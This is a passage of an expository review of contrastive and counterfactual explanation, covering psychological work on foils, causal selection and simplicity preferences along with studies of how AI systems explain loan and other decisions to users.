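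Lipton thinks people use foils because the plain counterfactual question is too vague. If there had been no famine in India, the rains might have come beforehand, or the government might have stored more food. Someone who compares India with other countries that had a drought takes the drought as given and looks for another cause, such as the lack of food reserves. If they (instead) compare the famine year with earlier years in India, they take the lack of reserves as given and arrive at the drought. The foil holds fixed everything the two cases share, even things the person asking doesn't know about.

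Asking for a contrast also helps with repairs. If a car is belching black smoke, a complete list of causes would include many things the engine needs to run at all, and removing one of those could stop the car from starting. The answer to "why is it smoking rather than running normally?" is more likely to identify the fault.

### Questions without a foil

Gijsbers describes an objection by Paul Humphreys and Markwick to the claim that every why-question has a foil. They imagine someone asking why a piece of copper burned green. This person may just want the green colour explained, without wondering why it wasn't red.

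A defender of foils can reply that the foil is all the other colours. If the person rejects that too, the defender can ask "why did it burn green rather than not burn green?" But David-Hillel Ruben calls this kind of phrase a "tedious pleonasm" for the plain question. This complaint is fair because a foil that rules nothing out adds nothing to the question. Sober says that "rather than not" often doesn't pick out a definite question either, although it does in "why are there some tigers rather than none?"

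Gijsbers has a better reply, which is that a person who wants to know why there is a green flame, and rejects every foil, is asking for everything that made a difference to it. Nobody can provide that. Even a sufficient set of causes may not satisfy them. Gijsbers imagines seeing a colleague, Peter, fall past a third-floor window. Someone explains that Peter was falling past the fifth floor a second earlier and that nothing was there to stop him. These causes guarantee that he would fall past the third floor, but the onlooker is about as puzzled as before, because they want to know why Peter isn't safely inside.

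On this view, a contrastive explanation is part of the full explanation, which nobody ever gives. It can also be much easier to provide. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it doesn't explain why he went out that evening. Gijsbers concludes that the two sides now disagree only about which of these should be called an "explanation". Psychologists can leave that question open, because they need only the weaker claim that people often have a foil in mind and that the foil affects which answers they accept.

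### Abnormal causes

Foils also help explain why people single out one cause among many. A forest fire started by lightning also needs oxygen, but people say the lightning caused it. They may be comparing the day of the fire with an ordinary day, when there was oxygen but no lightning.

Harold Kelley's theory, the leading psychological theory of the 1960s and 1970s, instead held that people look for patterns across many cases. Suppose John laughs at a comedian. On this theory, people attribute his laughter to something about John if nobody else laughs at the comedian, and to something about the comedian if John laughs at no other. Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, argued that people's judgements departed systematically from the predictions of such theories. They proposed that people look for an abnormal condition, which passes both a counterfactual and a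 contrastive test. Lightning that starts a fire passes both, because the fire wouldn't have started without it and there is no lightning on a normal day. Hilton and Slugoski tested the idea in two experiments. *Attribution in conversational context*, which studied how people adapt explanations to what the listener knows, reported further support for it.

However, people sometimes choose the normal condition over the abnormal one, depending on how the causes combine. In *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, Quillien and Lucas describe an experiment about a computer with a bug that deletes emails whenever anyone logs in. Two employees log in at the same moment, and only one of them has permission. People consider the employee *with* permission to be more of a cause of the deletion. Other experiments varied how probable two events were. People gave more weight to an improbable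 event when the outcome needed both events, and to a probable one when either was enough.

### Imagining how else things could have gone

Quillien and Lucas explain both patterns with one procedure. People imagine various ways the situation could have turned out and judge how strongly each factor correlates with the outcome across these alternatives. The factor with the highest correlation seems to them to be the most important cause.

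Suppose that factor A is present 90% of the time and factor B 10% of the time, independently of each other. In the simplest version of the model, people imagine alternatives in proportion to how probable they are. Out of 100 imagined cases, they would get:

| Factors present | Cases | Outcome if both are needed | Outcome if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | yes | yes |
| A only | 81 | no | yes |
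| B only | 1 | no | yes |
| Neither | 9 | no | no |

If both factors are needed, the outcome occurs in nine of the ten cases with B and never without it, but in only nine of the 90 cases with A. The correlation with the outcome is about 0.94 for B and 0.10 for A, so people should choose the rare factor, as they do with lightning and oxygen. If either factor is enough, the outcome occurs in all 90 cases with A and in only one of the ten without it. B makes little difference because A has usually produced the outcome already. The correlations swap, so people should choose the common factor.

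This version ignores what actually happened, but people tend to imagine alternatives that are close to it. The full model therefore mixes the two:

probability of imagining a factor = s × (1 if it was actually present, otherwise 0) + (1 − s) × its usual probability

The number s lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 0.73 best fitted Quillien and Lucas's own experiments. With that value, if A and B were both actually present, people would imagine A in 97% of the alternatives and B in 76%. The correlations become 0.28 for A and 0.95 for B when both are needed, and 0.49 for A and 0.14 for B when either is enough. People should therefore still choose B in the first case and A in the second, as before, though the two cases no longer give the same pair of figures in reverse.

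### How well the model fits

Two of the experiments show why it matters what actually happened. People considered a game in which a player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins if at least two of the balls are coloured. The chance of drawing a coloured ball was 5% in one urn, 50% in another and 95% in the third. People rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that a player had won because of each coloured ball.

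When the player had drawn three coloured balls, people rated the ball from the 50% urn highest (6.52, compared with 5.52 for the 5% urn and 5.12 for the 95% urn). A simple preference for rare or common causes does not easily explain this. The model explains it because in many imagined rounds the 5% urn gives a black ball and the 95% urn a coloured one, so the result of the game depends on the 50% urn. When the player had instead drawn a black ball from the 95% urn, other participants rated the ball from the 5% urn higher than the one from the 50% urn (7.65 against 6.36). Both groups had practised on the same urns in the same way, so the difference must come from what the player drew.

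Quillien and Lucas compared the full model with a version that ignores what happened (s = 0) and with a rival model by Thomas Icard and colleagues. The rival combines whether the cause was necessary on this occasion with whether it is generally sufficient. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings. The first row combines the two experiments that used three urns.

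| Game | Full model | s = 0 | Necessity and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three urns, any two coloured balls win | .99 | .25 | .67 |
| Three urns, one ball of each colour wins | .80 | .30 | .98 |
| Pinball | .91 | .08 | .81 |

The version with s = 0 does badly in every game, so the figures of 0.94 and 0.10 illustrate the idea better than they predict people's ratings. The version with a fitted s is closer to the rival. The rival did better in the second game, although the two were almost level there when Quillien and Lucas analysed individual ratings instead of averages. The first two rows also rest on only five averages each, and they chose s to fit these same games. A separate experiment is clearer evidence against the rival. A player drew coloured balls from four urns when three would have been enough, so no single ball was necessary. The rival predicts that people will then favour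 the probable draws, but the 37 participants favoured the improbable ones (6.45 against 5.35).

Other evidence shows more directly that people imagine alternatives. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes experiments with video clips in which ball A hits ball B and B goes through a gate. One group judged whether A caused this, and another judged whether B would have missed the gate without A. Across 18 clips, the two groups' average answers correlated at .96. When researchers tracked people's eyes, about a quarter of rapid eye movements ended near the path B would have taken without A among people judging causes, compared with 8% among people who only judged where B went.

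But people care about more than whether a factor changed the outcome. In another clip, ball A hits a stationary ball B, which knocks ball E through the gate. People gave B a fair amount of responsibility, although they thought E would have gone in without B. Gerstenberg attributes this to B's effect on how E got there.

A test in 2026 used a more complicated system. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, taught 47 students how four hormones affect one another in mice. Hormone A usually produces B, and either B or C can produce D. The students then judged, for particular mice, which hormones were responsible for D and what would have happened if some hormone had been different. Rehder and colleagues, who include Quillien, compared four models of how people imagine alternatives:

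- The first used Quillien and Lucas's formula.
- A new model started from what actually happened and moved away from it in a limited number of random steps.
- Another new model also took random steps, but only among combinations of the four hormones, without representing the hidden factors that might affect them.
- A baseline ignored what had actually happened.

The first two models tied, with an average correlation of about .68 with each student's judgements. The third reached .61 and the baseline .57. For judgements of responsibility, the leading models' correlation with the students' average answers was about .95, but it fell to .73 when the researchers calculated it for each student separately. So the models describe a group much better than they do any one person. The baseline was the best fit for about a fifth of the students, so some people may pay little attention to what actually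 happened. All four models assume that people then choose causes by correlation, so the test can't show whether that assumption is better than Icard's.

### When people name both causes

Most of these experiments asked people to rate each cause separately, so they show which cause people consider most important, but not that people would name only that one. In the first urn game, even the lowest-rated ball had an average rating slightly above the middle of the scale.

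Wang and Zhu (2019), in *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations*, let people choose a combination of causes. In their first experiment, a current carries an unmanned sailboat to one place. On a second trip, the current and a wind carry it somewhere else. Students chose what the second result was due to, compared with the first. Under the Difference Condition, the answer is the wind, because the current was there both times. Of the 40 students who saw this comparison, 15% chose the wind alone and 75% chose the wind and the current together. Among another 40 students who read only about the second trip, 78% chose both.

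The second experiment used everyday events, with 40 students in each of two groups. Overall, 74% of answers named a joint influence when students saw no comparison, and 66% to 68% did when they saw one. Wang and Zhu conclude that comparisons make no difference, because people want an explanation that is sufficient for the effect. But their results for a stone that breaks a piece of glass suggest otherwise:

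| What students read | Due to the stone | Due to the glass | Due to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stone breaks the glass | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Tofu doesn't break the glass, but the stone does | 22.5% | 2.5% | 75% |
| The stone doesn't break a steel plate, but it breaks the glass | 5% | 40% | 55% |

When the problem included the steel plate, 40% of students chose the glass alone as the cause, though most still chose both causes. Almost no students chose the glass alone without the plate. Wang and Zhu's conclusion depends on totals that combine all single-cause answers, which hides this change from one single cause to another. The change was much smaller in the other problems, about salt dissolving, people laughing and people getting angry.

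The response options also affect which explanations people choose, and leaving out the joint answer exaggerates how much people prefer a single cause. Wang and Zhu argue that earlier studies found a preference for the single difference because they offered only two answers, each naming one factor. Figures in Hilton's review support this argument. People chose combinations of causes 61% and 48% of the time in two studies that listed every combination, compared with 35% and 37% in two that didn't.

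However, asking what a broken piece of glass is "due to" differs from asking why the glass broke rather than the steel plate. Wang and Zhu expect that people asked the second question would answer that glass is more brittle, but they didn't test this. The sailboat question is the best evidence against both their expectation and the contrastive thesis, because it asked for a comparison and most students still named both causes. But it was a single question, and students who overlooked the words "compared with" would have been right to choose both, since the boat's final position did depend on the current.

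Lipton's account allows for both kinds of answer. Naming the wind is enough for someone who already takes the current for granted, while someone with no comparison in mind may need to hear about both. The available results fit this account, except in the sailboat case. A proper test would give people the same events and the same options, and change only whether the question includes "rather than".

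## Contrastive and counterfactual explanations from AI systems

A program can compare its output with an alternative in two ways. A contrastive explanation lists the differences between the reasons for the program's answer and the reasons for a specific alternative, called the foil. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different answer. A loan applicant can get quite different advice from the two, though people often treat them as the same thing.

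### One refusal in both forms

Suppose a bank's program adds up points and approves any loan application that scores at least 40. Applicants get 1 point for each £1,000 of income, 3 for each year in their current job and 10 if they have never missed a payment. They lose 1 point for each £1,000 they want to borrow. Maria and her neighbour Tom both apply.

| | Maria | Points | Tom | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
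| Income | £30,000 | 30 | £30,000 | 30 |
| Years in current job | 2 | 6 | 8 | 24 |
| Missed payments | none | 10 | none | 10 |
| Loan requested | £20,000 | −20 | £20,000 | −20 |
| Total | | 26 | | 44 |

If Maria asks why the program refused her but approved Tom, it can subtract her points from his row by row. Their points differ only for years in the job, so the contrastive explanation is that Tom has been in his job for eight years and Maria for two. This explanation omits everything they share, as Lipton's Difference Condition requires.

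For a counterfactual, the program looks for a change that would give Maria 14 more points. She would get them with an income of £44,000, a loan of only £6,000, or five more years in her job. Two of these changes are unrelated to the difference between her and Tom.

In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) distinguishes questions that compare two real cases, like Maria's question about Tom, from questions that compare a real case with an imagined alternative, or foil, such as "why did you call this bird a crow rather than a magpie?" Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) note in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that contrastive and counterfactual explanations are harder to tell apart when a program can only output yes or no. The question "Why refused rather than approved?" has only one possible foil, and the obvious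 answer is whatever change would have led to approval.

### Which changes count as realistic

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) searches for counterfactuals in a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of questions, with a branch for each answer. The method starts from the end point of a refused application, finds nearby end points that mean approval, and lists the answers that would have to change. A neural network has no such branches, so a common method is to adjust the input step by step until the output flips, with a penalty for moving far from the original.

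The usual measure of how far an input has moved is:

distance = sum over all features of (size of the change ÷ range of the feature)

Suppose incomes vary by up to £100,000, loans by up to £50,000 and years in a job by up to 40. The table gives the distance for each of Maria's options, and a weighted distance that multiplies each change by how hard Maria would find it.

| Change | Distance | Maria's weight | Weighted distance |
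|---|---|---|---|
| Five more years in the job | 0.125 | 5 | 0.625 |
| £14,000 more income | 0.14 | 3 | 0.42 |
| £14,000 smaller loan | 0.28 | 1 | 0.28 |

The best advice for Maria is to wait five years if we use the plain measure, but to ask for a smaller loan if we use her own weights.

Choudhury and colleagues showed 20 online workers 20 refused loan applications, each with two counterfactuals. One was closer to the application on an unweighted measure of distance, and the other was closer on a weighted measure that used the same weights for everyone. The workers preferred the first about 64% of the time. Weights might still help, because the researchers chose the ones used here, and the workers disagreed with those weights and with one another. One worker, for example, would rather have moved to a government job than borrowed less. The 64% also covers only pairs where the two measures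 favoured different counterfactuals, so the unweighted measure might do better on ordinary pairs.

Some workers chose a counterfactual only because the other required an impossibly large change. After a longer study with 41 people, the researchers proposed that people first reject changes beyond a personal limit and then choose the one they find least demanding. This model predicted 84% of choices between counterfactuals. But a bank using it would have to ask each applicant a series of questions before giving an explanation.

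A change can also stop working if the applicant's other circumstances change. If Maria gets her £44,000 by moving to a new job, she loses her 6 points for two years' service, ends up with 34 and is refused again. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that no method can do all three of these things for every program: always give an answer, mention only values that differ from the applicant's own, and guarantee a different output whatever happens to the other features. The usual definition of a counterfactual requires only that the output will change if everything else stays the same, and a bank could at least state that condition in its explanation.

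*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) presents a program that uses counterfactuals to explain the behaviour of smart homes. It generally discards counterfactuals that require changes nobody can make, such as sunnier weather. It ranks the rest by how many changes they need, how recent and how unusual the circumstances are, and what else in the house would change. In the paper's example, Alice walks into her living room in the evening and wonders why the lamp is on. The explanation is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty, which is little help to someone who wants to be in the room with the lamp off.

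This answer is also false under the rules in the example. One rule turns the lamp on after 5 p.m., another turns it on after sunset, and the rule that turns it off in an empty room ranks between them. Whichever end of the ranking has priority, one of the "on" rules outranks the "off" rule and would have kept the lamp on. The mistake may be in the example rather than the program, but it shows how a counterfactual can sound reasonable without being true. Designers can easily check a counterfactual by running the system on the changed input.

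### Which foil the person has in mind

Maria named her foil, but people usually leave it out. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) investigated how listeners fill it in. Two hundred people read 15 short stories. In one, Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group was told that someone asked why she opened it, and chose what they thought the person meant, for example why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. Three other groups saw the same alternatives but answered different questions about them.

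| Question | Correlation with the foils people chose |
|---|---|
| What could happen next? (before the event) | .58 |
| Which alternative is closest to what happened? | .62 |
| What could have happened instead? (after the event) | .82 |

This is awkward for designers, because many programs select the foil that is closest to the actual output by their own calculations. However, the stories were simple, and participants could assume that the person asking knew exactly what they did, which a bank can't assume about its customers.

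Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the stories to four language models. With three options per story, random guessing would match people's most common foil in about five of the 15 stories. GPT-5.2 matched it in 10 and the older Llama 3.1 70B in 12, while two small models did little or no better than guessing. Newer models may do better, but a chatbot that guesses the wrong foil will give a fluent answer to a different question from the one the user meant.

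Buçinca and colleagues tried to predict the foil from data. Their task was to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. They trained one model on an expert's choices and another on the choices of ordinary people, and used the second to predict which wrong answer a user would be likely to give. The program then compared the two exercises on intensity, goals and preferences:

difference on a feature = weight × (fit of the suggested exercise − fit of the foil)

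Natalie, for example, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The program suggests pilates and predicts that most people would choose resistance training. The explanation omits her preference for indoor exercise because both options suit it. According to the explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. GPT-4 wrote the sentences, but the calculation determined which features they covered.

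### Whether contrasts teach people anything

To find out whether these explanations improve people's own skill, Buçinca and colleagues analysed results from 628 people in five groups. Everyone chose exercises for five fictional people without help, then for 14 more with whatever help their group received, and finally for another five alone. One group got no help. Another got one-sided explanations, which gave all the reasons for the suggestion but no foil. The other three groups saw the suggestion contrasted with the predicted foil, with a random foil, or with the answer they had just given. The suggestions were right in ten of the 14 rounds.

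| Help in the middle rounds | Correct afterwards, alone | Followed wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with own answer | 43% | 59% |

People who saw contrasts with the predicted foil did significantly better afterwards than those who saw one-sided explanations (p = .02). The gain was less than half a question out of five, but people had seen only 14 short explanations, and the contrasts didn't make them less accurate while they had help. The researchers didn't test whether the gain lasted.

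The evidence that the prediction itself mattered is weaker. The predicted foil's advantage over a random one could be due to chance (p = .09). Contrastive explanations that used people's own answers as foils, which should be the perfect foils, didn't do significantly better than one-sided explanations. A random exercise was often a sensible choice too, so the test may have been too weak to show a difference between predicted and random foils.

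Contrastive explanations didn't help people reject bad advice. When the program's suggestion was wrong, the foil was also wrong and usually less tempting, so the comparison made the suggestion look good. The program took these wrong suggestions from the model of ordinary people's choices but calculated its reasons with the expert's weights, so the explanations didn't describe how it had reached those suggestions. How much people learned was unrelated to how competent they felt.

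### Whether people prefer them

In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of explanation people like. In 2022, they had 698 people each read about one decision by an AI system and rank six explanations of it. The decisions included a loan refusal, a late arrival time from a driving app, medical diagnoses and film recommendations. The table summarises the six explanations of the loan refusal.

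| Type | What it told the applicant |
|---|---|
| Complete | Every factor, from credit score to monthly rent |
| Counterfactual | A job paying over $40,000 could have brought approval |
| Contrast with someone else | An approved customer had a job and earned $32,500 more |
| Contrast with own past | The bank approved you two years ago, when you had a job |
| Similar case, main points | The most similar refused customer had a lower credit score |
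| Similar case, in full | The most similar refused customer also had no job, and matched you in savings, age and more |

Overall, people preferred the complete explanation and rated it highest for trust, usefulness, understandability and sufficiency. However, they found it harder to pick out the important information in it than in most of the other explanations. Counterfactuals ranked second to last for sufficiency and understandability. But for the loan refusal, people liked the counterfactual and the contrast with an approved customer best. For the late arrival, a contrast with the driver's usual journey did about as well as the complete explanation.

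The difference probably arises because someone who has just been refused a loan wants to know what to do about it. But the complete explanations also contained many more facts, so they may have done better overall because people like more information, not because they dislike contrasts. In their comments, 135 people judged explanations by the features the explanations mentioned, often because they already believed those features mattered. One was sure that unemployment was the only reason that counted. Such preferences measure plausibility. They can't measure faithfulness, because the researchers wrote all the decisions and explanations themselves, so there was no system for the explanations to be faithful to.

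In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, which covers software agents that act on explicit goals, beliefs and preferences, Winikoff (2026) removed the difference in content by making the contrastive explanation a shortened version of the full one. Suppose an agent that wants coffee fetches its own staff card to get into the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to the shop's. The explanation of why it didn't borrow someone else's card keeps only two parts, that it had its own card and that it prefers to use that. In 1,000 randomly generated plans, full explanations kept growing as plans became more complex, but beyond about ten parts the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length.

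Winikoff then analysed answers from 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, one saw contrastive ones and one saw none. Afterwards, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for six situations. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two, the full explanation in two and showed no significant preference in the other two. In one of the situations where people preferred the full explanation, the robot had turned a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation said why it hadn't tossed the pancake instead, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff suspects that few people had tossing in mind.

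People who saw contrastive explanations trusted both machines more than people who saw full explanations. The median ratings out of 5 were 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. But the group with no explanations fell in between and didn't differ significantly from either. In two situations, people with no explanation were more confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who had read a full one. Contrastive explanations may therefore have done better only because full explanations put people off and contrastive ones are shorter.

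Trapp and colleagues compared causal explanations with counterfactual ones. They showed six puzzling scenes from smart buildings to 17 people recruited through personal contacts, and asked them to rank a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation. In one scene, the lights were at 70%. The causal explanation was that only one person was in the room, and the counterfactual was that the lights would be at 100% if someone had connected a device to the projector.

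People preferred neither causal nor counterfactual explanations overall. They ranked causal explanations first slightly more often, but also last more often. They found the wording of causal explanations much clearer (4.24 against 2.94 out of 5) but rated the content of the two types about equally (3.53 and 3.65). They tended to choose causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change something. These patterns make sense, but a study of 17 acquaintances is weak evidence for them. The study also classes the explanation that a door would be open if it weren't before 8.30 a.m. as actionable, although people can't change the time.

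### Whether automatic scores can replace ratings

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers usually judge counterfactuals by automatic scores, such as the distance between the original input and the counterfactual or the number of features changed. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Participants rated whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the model's output seemed accurate. The researchers then compared the average ratings with seven common automatic scores.

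Across all 85, only one score correlated significantly with the combined ratings (r = .31). It measures whether the changed case lies closer to real cases in its new class than to those in any other. The other six had correlations below .1. Combinations of scores did little better, and most models built from them predicted the ratings worse than guessing the average every time.

The results also varied by topic. For mushrooms, correlations between the ratings and scores such as the number of changes were as strong as −.64, while for obesity most correlations were positive. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted fewer changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. However, their rating scale ran from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Unless they reversed it first, which they don't mention doing, people's preferences were the opposite. In either case, the scores can't replace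 ratings, because a high score can go with good ratings on one topic and bad ratings on another. With at most 30 counterfactuals per topic, though, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships.

A score can correlate poorly with people's ratings without being faulty. Every counterfactual in the study changed the model's output, so all of them were true in that sense, but people could still dislike them. The score for number of changes correctly describes the explanation, but it is a mistake to use it as evidence that people will find the explanation good.

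### What people conclude from causes and counterfactuals

Readers of a counterfactual have to think about both the real situation and an imagined one, which may be why Trapp's participants found the wording harder. In one experiment, people writing diary entries about fictional events gave about twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual ones.

Warren, Keane and Byrne tested both types with a program that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some people read explanations like "John was over the limit because he drank many units", and others read that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk fewer. The counterfactual group was more satisfied and trusted the program more, but both groups became equally good at predicting its outputs. In related experiments by Celar and Byrne, counterfactuals made people's own decisions about whether to drive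 agree more often with the program's recommendations, which is useful only when the program is right.

With both types of explanation, people can also fail to draw the conclusion a designer expects. If people hear that someone who drank six units was over the limit, they will usually conclude the same about the next person who drinks six. Many no longer draw that conclusion once they remember that being over the limit also depends on whether the person has eaten. The same happens with counterfactuals. Maria would be wise to be similarly cautious about the £44,000, since the bank's promise depends on her staying in the same job.

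### When a contrast helps

These studies suggest that a contrast is most likely to help when its foil is one the person was considering, as in the pancake example. Asking is the simplest way to find out, but people in the exercise study who gave their own answer first felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw the predicted foil straight away. Counterfactuals seem to suit people who have had bad news and can do something about it.

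Studies have found mixed evidence on whether counterfactuals improve people's decisions. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), they significantly improved performance, particularly among people who had been told that the AI's accuracy was low. Those people may have read the explanations more critically. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found no difference in accuracy between counterfactuals and other kinds of AI help, although counterfactuals came closest to an improvement. Counterfactuals may help only people who already doubt the AI, but the exercise study gives some reason to question this. It asked one group to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which had made people less likely to accept bad advice in earlier research. That group followed wrong suggestions as often as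 the others did.

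## Simple, broad and complex explanations

If Maria's bank tells her only that she asked for too much money, she may like the explanation because it is short, or she may suspect that it leaves something out. Psychologists have found evidence for both reactions, partly because they have measured different things.

The usual measure of simplicity is the number of causes in an explanation. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, give the example of a patient who is tired and losing weight. Chronic fatigue syndrome would explain both symptoms with one cause, while insomnia and a poor appetite would explain them with two. Another measure counts only the causes that the explanation leaves unexplained. If depression led to both the insomnia and the poor appetite, the explanation contains three causes, but only the depression is unexplained.

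An explanation's breadth is the number of facts it accounts for. Insomnia explains the tiredness but not the weight loss, so it is a narrower explanation than chronic fatigue syndrome.

### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to diagnose an alien called Treda, who had purple spots and an invented symptom, sore minttels. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. When students did not know how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone as the most satisfying explanation.

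Choosing Tritchet's could just be good reasoning. If each disease independently affects one alien in ten, then one in ten has Tritchet's, but only one in a hundred has both of the others. To test this, Lombrozo told another 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had Tritchet's, 610 had one of the other diseases and 620 had the other. About 504 aliens would then have both of the others (610 × 620 ÷ 750), making that about ten times as likely as Tritchet's. Over a third of the students who saw these numbers still chose Tritchet's, as did 71% of students across all eight versions.

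Lombrozo expresses this preference as a prior, the probability that people give an explanation before they consider the evidence. The students chose as if they had multiplied the odds by about four in favour of the single disease:

odds of choosing one disease = 4 × (probability of that disease ÷ probability of having both others)

If two diseases are twice as likely as one, this gives 4 × 1/2 = 2. If people choose an explanation in proportion to how likely they think it is, two-thirds of the students should choose the single disease. The table compares this prediction with what students chose. The last column comes from 108 other students, who saw the aliens' test results one at a time instead of reading the totals.

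| Odds of one disease against two | Prediction with no preference | Prediction with four-to-one prior | Students who read totals | Students who saw aliens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94% | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| 9:10 | 47% | 78% | 89% | 59% |
| 2:3 | 40% | 73% | 61% | not tested |
| 1:2 | 33% | 67% | 67% | 56% |
| 1:10 | 9% | 29% | 39% | 41% |

Odds of four to one equal a probability of 80%. Lombrozo's exact estimate was 79% for the students who read totals, with a margin from 69% to 86%, and 68% for those who saw aliens.

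These figures describe the group and may not describe any individual student. If a third of students always chose the single disease and the rest chose in proportion to the probabilities, the percentages from top to bottom would be 96, 65, 60, 56 and 39, which is very close to the last column. Some people may therefore ignore the probabilities while others have no preference for simplicity.

The preference for simpler explanations also depends on how hard it is to see which explanation is more probable. In another experiment, the explanation with two diseases was one and a half times as likely as the one with a single disease. When Lombrozo also told students how many aliens had both diseases, only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of those who had to work it out. Other students didn't get this number and were asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying"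 one, and 46% of them still chose the single disease. Lack of mathematical skill doesn't seem to be the main reason for this preference, because 69% of the original 144 students solved a similar multiplication problem.

### Causes that nothing else explains

In these experiments, the explanation with the fewest causes also had the fewest unexplained causes. Pacer and Lombrozo designed two cases in which the two counts do not favour the same explanation. In the first, Hummel's disease can cause Tritchet's disease, which causes the symptoms. People chose between an explanation with both diseases and one in which Tritchet's arose by itself. Each explanation leaves one disease unexplained, and 44% of people chose the one with both diseases.

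In the second case, Hummel's disease can cause both Tritchet's and Morad's, which together cause the symptoms. This time, 83% preferred the explanation with all three diseases to one in which Tritchet's and Morad's arose separately. The three-disease explanation has more causes, but only one of them is unexplained.

That experiment counted only 36 people's answers, but a larger one with 291 people had similar results. Participants in the larger experiment first looked at 120 aliens and could see how often the diseases occurred together. In the second case, they chose the three-disease explanation more often than these frequencies justified, as if they had initially thought it 69% likely to be true. In the first case, they showed no preference beyond what the frequencies justified. About half of the people recruited for each experiment failed checks of whether they understood the instructions,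 so the results may not apply to less careful readers.

Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that people value a cause at the start of a chain because it is useful. Someone who knows about Hummel's disease can predict the other two diseases, and may be able to prevent them by treating it. In line with this, people preferred the three-disease explanation more strongly when Hummel's usually led to the other diseases than when it rarely did.

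The preference can also distort memory. When the evidence didn't favour the three-disease explanation, people who chose it tended to remember seeing more aliens that fitted it than they had seen. This bias was larger when they chose an explanation before estimating the numbers than when they estimated first, so choosing the explanation probably contributed to it.

### Ignoring what an explanation rules out

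Vrantsidis and Lombrozo propose in *Inside Ockham's Razor* that people prefer explanations with fewer causes because they consider the causes an explanation includes and ignore those it rules out.

Their example is an old clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs (A) always cause both problems, worn gears (B) always cause the slow running, and a winding malfunction (C) always causes the skipped hours. The three faults occur independently and are equally common. Someone can compare "A" with "B and C", which leaves open whether the clock has other faults, or compare "A, and neither B nor C" with "B and C, but not A". The table shows how probable each explanation is before anyone looks at the clock. Because the faults always produce their effects, the ratios between these probabilities stay the same after someone observes both problems.

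| Explanations | Each fault in 20% of clocks | Each fault in 80% of clocks |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| "B and C" | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| Ratio | 5:1 | 5:4 |
| "A, and neither B nor C" | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 |
| "B and C, but not A" | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 |
| Ratio | 4:1 | 1:4 |

When faults are rare, the single fault is more probable either way. When they are common, a clock usually has any given fault. "A, and neither B nor C" requires two faults to be absent, while the explanation with two faults requires only one to be absent, so the explanation with two faults is four times as probable.

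Vrantsidis and Lombrozo ran three studies with 982 people in total, and always stated which causes were absent. In the first, the correct response was to favour the one-fault explanation when faults were rare, and to favour the two-fault explanation just as strongly when faults were common. On average, people favoured the one-fault explanation in both cases, though less strongly when faults were common.

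The other studies tested whether people do better when the absent causes are harder to ignore. In one scenario, a factory has used exactly four ounces of oil. Machine A takes four ounces, and machines B and C take two each, so "A" explains the amount only if nobody refilled B or C. In scenarios like this, 34% of people correctly switched their preference between rare and common causes, compared with 16% when the absent causes made no difference to the outcome. When the third study described machines as being in low-power mode instead of not being on, the average bias towards the single cause disappeared. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because a general belief that causes are rare should have affected people's answers with both wordings.

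It also matters for Lombrozo's students, who chose between answers that didn't say which diseases were absent. If they took "Tritchet's syndrome" to mean that Treda had neither of the other diseases, then two diseases were about 290 times as likely as one in the version where the calculation above gave ten times. Lombrozo's reading is therefore more generous to the students.

### Explaining more facts

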